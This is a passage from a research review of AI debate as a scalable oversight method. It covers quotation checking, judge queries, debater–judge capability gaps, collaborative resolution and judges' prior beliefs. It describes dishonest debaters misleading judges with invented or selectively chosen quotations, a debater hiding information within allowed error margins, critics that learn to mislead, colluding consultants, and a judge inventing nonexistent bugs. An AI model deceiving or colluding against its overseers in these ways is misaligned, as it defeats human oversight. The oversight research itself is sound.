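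In an appendix, Khan and colleagues compare versions in which debaters could give only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending a wrong answer could invent events. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments lowered its accuracy in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because they are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Of the 16 human judges who later filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

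Another appendix test ran debates for up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge throughout, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. The best results came after one or two rounds. In consultancy, extra rounds helped, perhaps because a judge that kept asking questions became less likely to agree with the consultant.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

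A quote checker confirms that words appear in a text, but not what they mean there. A character who says them may be lying or joking. In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked debaters for a "passage" instead of a "quote", because models asked for quotes tended to pick lines of dialogue instead of the passages that supported their answers. Quoting only part of a sentence can also reverse its meaning. "The service takes two weeks" would pass the check even if a handbook said, "Do not assume that the service takes two weeks." And because Khan and colleagues' software ignored punctuation, a debater could turn a character's question into a statement and still get the verified label.

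Quotations that are fair in context can still mislead if they are chosen selectively. Suppose ten passages in a story bear on the question, eight favouring the right answer and two favouring the wrong one. A consultant defending the wrong answer can show the judge only those two. A debate in which each side can quote two passages is better, but the judge still sees two against two and doesn't learn that the story as a whole clearly favours one answer.

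The judges' mistakes fit this picture. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. Better searching could fix many of those errors. It would do less for the 26% of failed debates in which the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. (Many of the failures had more than one cause.)

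A debater can also select true statements for a purpose unrelated to the verdict. In the holiday debate, the debater for Bali could win honestly while choosing facts that make one airline look good. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical version of this. One debater reports a probability for each step of a calculation. If the opponent disputes a report, the judge rejects it only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can shift each report slightly within that margin, still win, and convey information about something the judge was never asked to decide. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for a consistent lean across several rounds. This gives the judge more work but catches shifts that no single report would reveal.

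### Questions to the debaters

A judge who suspects that a debater is leaving something out could ask about it. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting the judge post comments or questions to both debaters between rounds. Human judges were exactly as accurate as when they only read the debate, and AI judges became less accurate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

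One explanation is that the opponent was already raising the points a careful judge would have raised. A debater's failure to address the judge's questions contributed to only 5% of the failed debates. In a consultancy the judge has no opponent to help, and asking questions works poorly. If the judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it.

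The judge's questions may be more useful when debaters can cite outside sources, because the judge then has to decide whether those sources are any good. A quotation from a web page can be accurate and still repeat a mistake, whereas a genuine quotation from a hidden story is at least part of the text that decides the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters could quote and link to reference sources, and AI judges were instructed to demand specific evidence, probe inconsistencies and consider each source's credibility.

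*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates questions that only clarify from checks that count as evidence. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Suppose an AI tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no clashes. Asking the AI to explain its reasoning may help the organiser decide what to look at, but it doesn't support the claim. The organiser can get evidence by picking one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checking it against the room bookings. If at least one requirement is broken, this check will find a problem with probability at least 1/J.

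### When two queries were worse than none

An experiment published in April 2026 tested whether a small number of factual queries would help a judge. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their governments, histories and unresolved problems, and then generated 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy compared with its rival's. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it by forcing the alliance to develop iron smelting. The wrong answer was that the blockade had weakened it because the alliance lost its tin supply and paid heavily for an inferior substitute.

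Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, with the first speaker chosen at random. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask a checker whether the description supported a claim from the debate. The checker, another copy of the 70B model, had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

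The experimenter ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and had the judges decide them with different numbers of queries. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

When the larger judge could make two queries, it sided with the dishonest debater in about 30 debates, compared with 6 when it could check nothing. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main patterns.

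In one pattern, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. This pattern accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

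In the other, the judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the checker confirmed it, the judge took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole case. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this kind. For example, confirming that the alliance lost its tin would not settle whether it ended up stronger.

The experimenter suspected that the first pattern came from a flaw in the experiment's design, not a deep problem with debate. That is probably right for the mistake about the penalty, which a better checker might avoid, but it doesn't explain the whole result. If a perfect checker had prevented 60% of the larger judge's roughly 24 extra errors, the dishonest debater would still have won about 16 of 318 debates, or 5%, compared with 1.9% without queries. Real checkers also make mistakes, so a designer who lets a judge consult a search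 engine or another model will have to allow for some false rejections.

The 0% rate of dishonest wins with 20 queries is much less certain because it comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 5.3%, as with five queries, about one in eight sets of 39 debates would have no dishonest wins. The result suggests that thorough checking removes the harm, but it can't show that 20 queries are better than none.

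The larger judge also had little room to improve. It was right 98% of the time without checking anything, so queries could correct at most six mistakes but could cause more than 300. The experimenter reported no test in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so it's unclear how much of that 98% came from the debate. Queries might help more where debaters defend wrong answers more skilfully.

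### Choosing what to check

The two failures have different causes, and giving the judge more queries doesn't fix both. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each extra check can catch a false claim but can also wrongly fail a true one.

Suppose the conference schedule has ten requirements, one of them is broken, and the organiser checks one at random ten times, possibly picking the same one more than once. Even if the organiser never makes a mistake, the schedule will pass all ten checks 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose no requirement is broken, but the organiser wrongly fails a sound requirement 5% of the time. If one failed check is enough to reject a schedule, the organiser will reject this good schedule 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

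A debate can avoid most of this if the opponent names the broken requirement and the organiser checks it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a judge would have to read under such a rule. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other either accepts the calculation or points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step the opponent named, its two inputs and its claimed result. If the calculation has s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits, most of which identify the disputed step.

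Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the judge can't read much less than this. If an answer depends on all n pieces of input, the judge in any debate protocol must read at least about log₂(n) bits. But the guarantee assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly and that an honest opponent can always find the false step.

In the April experiment, the judge chose the queries. Letting each debater pick an opponent's claim to check would probably reduce the second kind of failure, because an honest debater has no reason to use a query on a claim that is true but irrelevant. It might make the first kind worse, since a debater trained to lie could learn which true claims the checker tends to reject and pick those.

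### Judges with tools and sources

Several recent projects give AI judges tools for checking text, but they don't involve debaters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that first decides whether fact-checking, running code or checking arithmetic would help it assess a text. For fact-checking, the system splits the text into separate facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and compares it with web search results. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), a judge of programming work searches for outside evidence when it meets a technical claim, such as one about how a standard library function behaves.

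Most earlier systems gave the judge a tool only after training. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the judge to write code, run it and use the result in its reasoning, for example to check a step in a calculation. Such training might help a judge learn which checks are worth making, a weakness of the untrained judges in the April experiment.

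Splitting a speech into facts and checking them all also removes the need to choose which ones to check. But it wouldn't catch a debater who misleads by leaving facts out, because every fact in the speech could be true. The opponent is better placed than a fact-checking tool to tell the judge what is missing.

Studies suggest that human fact-checkers should see evidence before they see an AI's opinion of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking whether statements by AI models were true. When the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was better placed. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people using an AI fact-checker cared most about the underlying evidence, whether or not the system also gave explanations, but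 they found explanations useful as a sign of where the system might be unreliable.

These findings agree with Khan and colleagues' result that quotations worked better without arguments. They may not fully apply to debate, however, because a debater, unlike a search engine, chooses evidence that helps its side.

### How much of the benefit is retrieval

Debate could have helped Khan and colleagues' judges in two ways. It could have brought them evidence from the hidden story (retrieval), or it could have helped them reason about that evidence. Their figures for the AI judge allow a rough comparison:

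| What the AI judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% |
| One side's quotations and arguments | 54% |
| Both sides' quotations and arguments | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

Adding an opponent raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. Since quotations alone did even better than quotations with arguments, most of that gain probably came from the passages the opponent found rather than its rebuttals. The tests with different numbers of rounds also support this, because one round lets each side quote but not reply. Kenton and colleagues likewise concluded that checked quotations contributed more to the result than argument did. They doubted that people supervising far more capable systems would have such a convenient tool.

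Retrieval can still be valuable. An investigator can't read a thousand long transcripts of AI agents at work, and two AIs competing to find the passages that matter could save a lot of time. Competition matters because a single AI could leave out whatever hurt its case. But when the source is short enough for the judge to read, the judge should read it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every judge did best with the full article, even the weakest, which gained nothing from debate.

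Debate has helped AI judges much less when they can see everything the debaters can. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 such debates in which their strongest judge made a mistake. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A quote checker or search engine would not have helped there. Of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, six had an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater exploited, and only one was impossible to decide without outside information.

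Debate can give judges information they lack even when the debaters have no private text. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had none, and the human judges who improved were not experts on the discoveries under debate. As judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85% of the time before the debate, and afterwards GPT-5.2 did somewhat better and Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat worse. These results are what we would expect if debate mainly helps judges who lack the facts, but people and AI models differ in many other ways that could explain them.

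Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from a judge doesn't reduce the judge's ability to reason, so experiments that hide a story from the judge provide little evidence about a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the argument.

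## How far the judge may lag behind the debaters

A capability gap can exist without an information gap. Suppose the traveller and both AIs in the holiday debate have read the passport office's handbook. Only the AIs notice that two rules, forty pages apart, together make the trip to Bali impossible.

A quotation can close an information gap at once by giving the judge the missing fact. To close a capability gap, a debater has to break its reasoning into steps the judge can follow, and the judge has to make the effort to follow them. If the judge can't or won't, a sound argument and a clever false one will look much the same.

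### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the solo solve rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly on its own. It is only loosely related to judging ability, because recognising a correct solution is often easier than finding one.

Elo ratings can measure general ability as well as skill in debate. Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people which of two unnamed models' answers they prefer. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. Because general rankings cover many abilities at once, including persuasion, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used leaderboards to choose a debater stronger than its AI judges. But a general ranking can't show how large the gap between debater and judge is on a particular task, and it doesn't include human judges.

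Classification skill is the closest measure of what a judge does. The experimenter shows a model a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is right. Testing both the judge and the critic this way shows which is better at spotting wrong answers. Classification skill can differ greatly from the solve rate. In the study described next, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of puzzles but judged a stronger model's solutions to them fairly well.

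### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge who can see everything the debaters see. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each pairing, the stronger model proposed a solution and also played the critic. Before the discussion began, the critic decided whether to agree with the solution. The proposer and critic then exchanged two rounds of speeches, written simultaneously, and the judge ruled on the solution. The comparison protocol was open consultancy, which has no critic.

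The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
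| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are too large to be due to chance. The last two are consistent with no effect, although the study could have missed a benefit smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, it mostly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted a solution in 27.7% of all consultancies and 18.5% of all debates. It rarely rejected a correct solution in either. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it.

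The gap in solve rate between judge and debater poorly explains which judges benefited. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge trailed its debater by 8.5 percentage points and gained a lot, while the gpt-oss judge trailed by 8.7 points and gained almost nothing.

### A critic worth hearing and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying the proposer's answers and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarising them as testimony.

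To test the first condition, they compared the critic's stances with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the proposed solution. To test the second, they had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an input. The critic's scores below are calculated from their published counts of right and wrong stances.

| Debater and judge | Judge's score, solution only | Critic's score | Correct verdicts with checking, consultancy | Correct verdicts with checking, debate |
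|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge, and the judge's score rose to about the critic's level. In the other two, the critic had little or nothing to add, and its presence seems to have reduced the judge's effort.

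Two of the published debates show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted totals as low as n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. After reading the critic's objection, the judge tried an impossible total on a tree of three points, a case neither debater had run, and found that the program failed.

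In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge replied with a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the two conditions is still thin. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings highest one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five. In every pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so it is unclear whether a judge that checks carefully would gain anything from a critic no better than itself, or whether a judge that doesn't would gain from a much better one. No person reviewed Claude's labels, though a fall from 82% to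 31% is probably too large for labelling errors to explain.

The first condition may even account for nearly all of debate's benefit. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it caught) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are usually harder for the judge too. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who wrote the post, suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from a good critic and a judge who accepts what it says without scrutiny.

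Copying the critic would be a serious limitation, because it makes the judge only as trustworthy as the critic. These critics had little reason to mislead anyone, because the prompt described the debate as a collaborative review in which proposer and critic could both win. One commenter on the post objected that this was a grading aid and not adversarial debate, which is what matters for supervising systems that might not cooperate. The authors agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds in training.

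### When the judge catches up

Elasky and colleagues closed the gap between judge and debaters by keeping the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model. They also tried a simpler judge prompt, because the original told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through its own example, and the smaller judge sometimes responded by reporting bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, citing an error that the line above prevented.

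| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

Debate's gain over consultancy shrank because judges got better at consultancy, while debate scores hardly changed. In the last row, the gain could be due to chance. With a critic, the weaker judge did about as well as the stronger one, which is good news for anyone who can only afford, or only trusts, the weaker judge. But about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the weaker judge bad at consultancy. The simpler prompt doesn't help every judge, since it made the gpt-oss judge worse under every protocol.

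In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the rebuttals cut the cost for the Gemini pairing from $0.49 per puzzle to about $0.13. These results cover single verdicts on debates between untrained debaters, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

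### Mathematics

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on competition mathematics, and the picture became less tidy. Each number is the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
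| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes for debate over consultancy, for a total of five successes in eight. The gpt-oss pairing had failed on code, so whether debate helps a judge depends on the task as well as the models.

However, all three judges did worse with consultancy than with no discussion. Two of them did at least as well with the solution alone as with a full debate. For the gpt-oss judge, the critic mostly offset the harm done by the proposer's argument for its solution, which a designer could have avoided by leaving that argument out. Only the judge in the first pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone, by about 5 points rather than the 15 that a comparison with consultancy suggests.

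The commenter who questioned the friendly critic also objected that debate might score better just by making judges accept less often, because a judge that guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 if its guesses are evenly split than if it nearly always accepts. Elasky and colleagues then recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Any random guesser scores zero on this measure, however often it accepts. All five successes were still successes under Youden's J, and their gains in plain accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

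### Ratings for judges and debaters

Five or eight pairings are too few to show how debate changes as the capability gap gradually widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this change in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models of very different ability judge one another's debates. Each debate had three rounds of speeches, and the questions came from four datasets, with 20 from each. When a question had a source article, the judge could not see it, so those debates combined an information gap with the capability gap.

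Every model received two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge should be right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge should be right 50% of the time when its rating equals the debater's, and 76% of the time when it is 200 points ahead. Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. They expected each line to be flat for models too weak to play, rise with general ability, and flatten again once the task became easy.

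On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they debated. That makes sense, because a more capable debater argues better for the honest side as well as the dishonest one. If debaters really don't get better at misleading judges as they become more capable, a judge's own ability matters more than how far it lags behind the debaters. On the fourth dataset, capability made little difference to either judging or misleading.

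Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Chatbot Arena points if it proceeded in steps, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding a hidden traitor, and 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code.

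Debate's lead over the other games comes mostly from its higher chance baseline, as the paper acknowledges. A judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The judge's 51.7% is barely better than chance, and the estimate settles near 50% as the gap grows. The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The result gives little reason to expect a very weak judge to decide debates correctly, but it can't show how large the gap can get before judges stop being useful.

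### Letting the experts settle it

If a judge is too weak to choose between two expert arguments, the experts could try to settle the matter first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a protocol on this idea, borrowing from human mediation. It runs as follows:

1. Two consultants answer a question independently. The discussion begins only if they disagree.
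2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on it.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and rewrites its reasoning.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and accepts or overrides them.

The aim is to find the crux, the point on which the disagreement depends. One question asked for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. One consultant chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The other chose 6 and kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, which also makes 24 but leaves out a 7. The crux is whether that expression uses all four numbers, and checking this settles the disagreement.

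Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could see the questions, as could the two models, but answered only 11% to 26% of them correctly on their own. On average, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after the two models discussed the question collaboratively and 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. Judges were more accurate after collaboration in 10 of 12 comparisons.

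Always trusting the stronger consultant in each pair, without any discussion, would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, which makes the average harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on questions where each consultant was right about half the time. Collaboration beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in nine of the 12 it also beat the 50% that comes from trusting either consultant. The three comparisons where it did not beat 50% all used Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set of questions.

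Collaboration helps the weakest judges because it leaves them very little to decide. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer 62% of the time, agree on the wrong one 36% of the time and disagree 2% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin when they disagree will be right 63% of the time, and a judge who always resolves those disagreements correctly will be right 64% of the time.

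Collaboration also makes poor use of a good judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did unaided on each set of questions. In tests with one pair of consultants, collaboration raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over debate for the weakest judges and lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The stronger judges could probably learn from hearing both sides, and collaboration usually removed one of them. With only three judges and three sets of questions, the pattern is suggestive at best.

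The more serious objection is that cooperating systems could mislead the judge together. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason honestly, and argue that dishonest ones would defeat debate just as easily. But debate seems harder to defeat this way, because a debater can win by exposing an opponent's lie, whereas consultants who share a goal have no such reason to expose each other. Debaters could also collude, as Engels and colleagues point out, but they would have to give up a chance of winning.

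Honest consultants already cause a milder version of the problem. So few discussions ended in disagreement that most of the judge's mistakes must have been wrong answers both consultants had come to support. Jiang and colleagues call these agreement traps and list them as a risk. A judge who accepts almost every agreement does not protect against them.

### What to measure before choosing a judge

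Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial on a small set of questions with known answers, drawn from the work the judge will supervise. The designer scores the judge when it sees only the proposed answers, then compares that with the critic's score when it takes a stance on the same answers. If the critic is no better than the judge, debate is unlikely to help. The mathematics results suggest keeping the judge's answer-only score as the baseline throughout, because consultancy can lower the judge's score, and a comparison with that lower score can make the judge look much improved.

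A small test set gives an imprecise estimate of debate's benefit. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for debate's gain in the Gemini pairing ran from 6 to 23 points. The answer key needs checking too. Elasky and colleagues dropped a popular programming benchmark after finding faults, such as tests that rejected correct programs, in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. With such tests, a critic could win by truthfully predicting that a good program would fail.

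A designer should also count how often the judge is right when the critic is wrong, and have some critics argue for the wrong verdict on purpose. If an honest critic is right 90% of the time, a judge that copies it will score 90%, while a judge that checks its claims might score 87%, so a trial with only honest critics would favour the judge that copies. But if the critic learns to mislead, as critics in some training runs have, and is wrong every time, the judge that copies will score zero, while the judge that checks might still score 60%.

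A judge from a different model family is also worth trying. In all eight pairings, the critic and judge came from the same developer and usually the same series, so they may share blind spots that a trial would not reveal. When a commenter raised this possibility, Elasky and colleagues thought it likely and planned to test it.

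## What judges already believe, what sways them, and whether several should vote

Two equally able judges can read the same debate and reach different verdicts because they started with different beliefs. For example, a judge who once missed a flight while waiting for a passport may side with the debater for Alaska before anyone quotes the handbook. The designer can partly control the effect of these beliefs by choosing the judges, what instructions they get, and whether one judge decides or several vote.

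*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several possible sources of systematic human error in a training signal, including idiosyncratic beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Judges with strong views

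In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges who held strong beliefs. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim about the disease was true. The judge then spent three rounds reading arguments from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant and asking questions, before answering again. The table shows judge accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

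| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

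Most of the damage came from consultants who argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of those sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a lone expert. In a debate, the opponent supplied the objections that mainstream judges didn't raise themselves.

Judges' confidence was also more informative after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge with no information who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

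The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the human results cover a single subject.

### People who read one debate each

Rahman and colleagues' judges each took part in several sessions and may have carried lessons from one to the next. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* showed each person only one debate or consultancy, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

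The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each one, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement, followed by ten narrower questions. For example, someone who believes nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights and held back an existing market.

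Participants first gave their general belief, then answered the narrower question and gave their confidence in that answer. About half held the false general belief. All participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which gave three speeches of up to 100 words, or questioned a single consultant. Afterward, they answered again.

| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
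|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant, while the small fall under consultancy was not. People changed their minds more often after a consultancy, but slightly more of them moved to the wrong answer than to the right one. Their average confidence also rose more with a consultant (from 57% to 73%) than with debaters (from 58% to 68%).

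The final score of 57.6% means that 53 of 92 people were right, which isn't clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance in groups this small. The changes of mind are better evidence, because 19 people moved to the right answer and only four to the wrong one. Another 127 people, who read debates before joining a group discussion, improved from 52% to 63%, but that gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

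After the debate, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with the false general belief, who were still wrong more often than right, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true one. Neither gain was significant on its own, and the first group had more room to improve because it started with lower accuracy.

A designer could therefore get better verdicts by choosing judges with true general beliefs, but would have to know which beliefs were true. On an open question, the designer can more realistically choose judges who disagree with each other, and record their beliefs beforehand to see whether the verdicts simply repeat those beliefs.

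Judges' confidence could help decide which verdicts to accept. In the single-judge and group experiments, 61% of everyone who read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident afterwards. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the verdicts. Using a confidence threshold would be risky after a consultancy, where confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

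The researchers also checked whether a debate changed more than one answer. After the debate, they asked 89 people a second question, about a different aspect of the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

### AI judges with a belief in the prompt

Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the judges' prompts. The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after a debate.

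| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

After a debate, people with a false belief tended to move towards the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did too, but GPT-5.2 moved further from it. Claude Sonnet 4 also moved further away, though that could be due to chance. The debate seems to have given GPT-5.2 more reasons to believe whatever the prompt already said.

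This may be weak evidence of how AI models revise their own beliefs. The judge's instructions were to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that defended a falsehood to the end may have been obeying the first instruction. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges given profiles modelled on real participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles. An assigned viewpoint can therefore raise or lower accuracy, so a designer who wants a varied panel has to test the effect of each profile.

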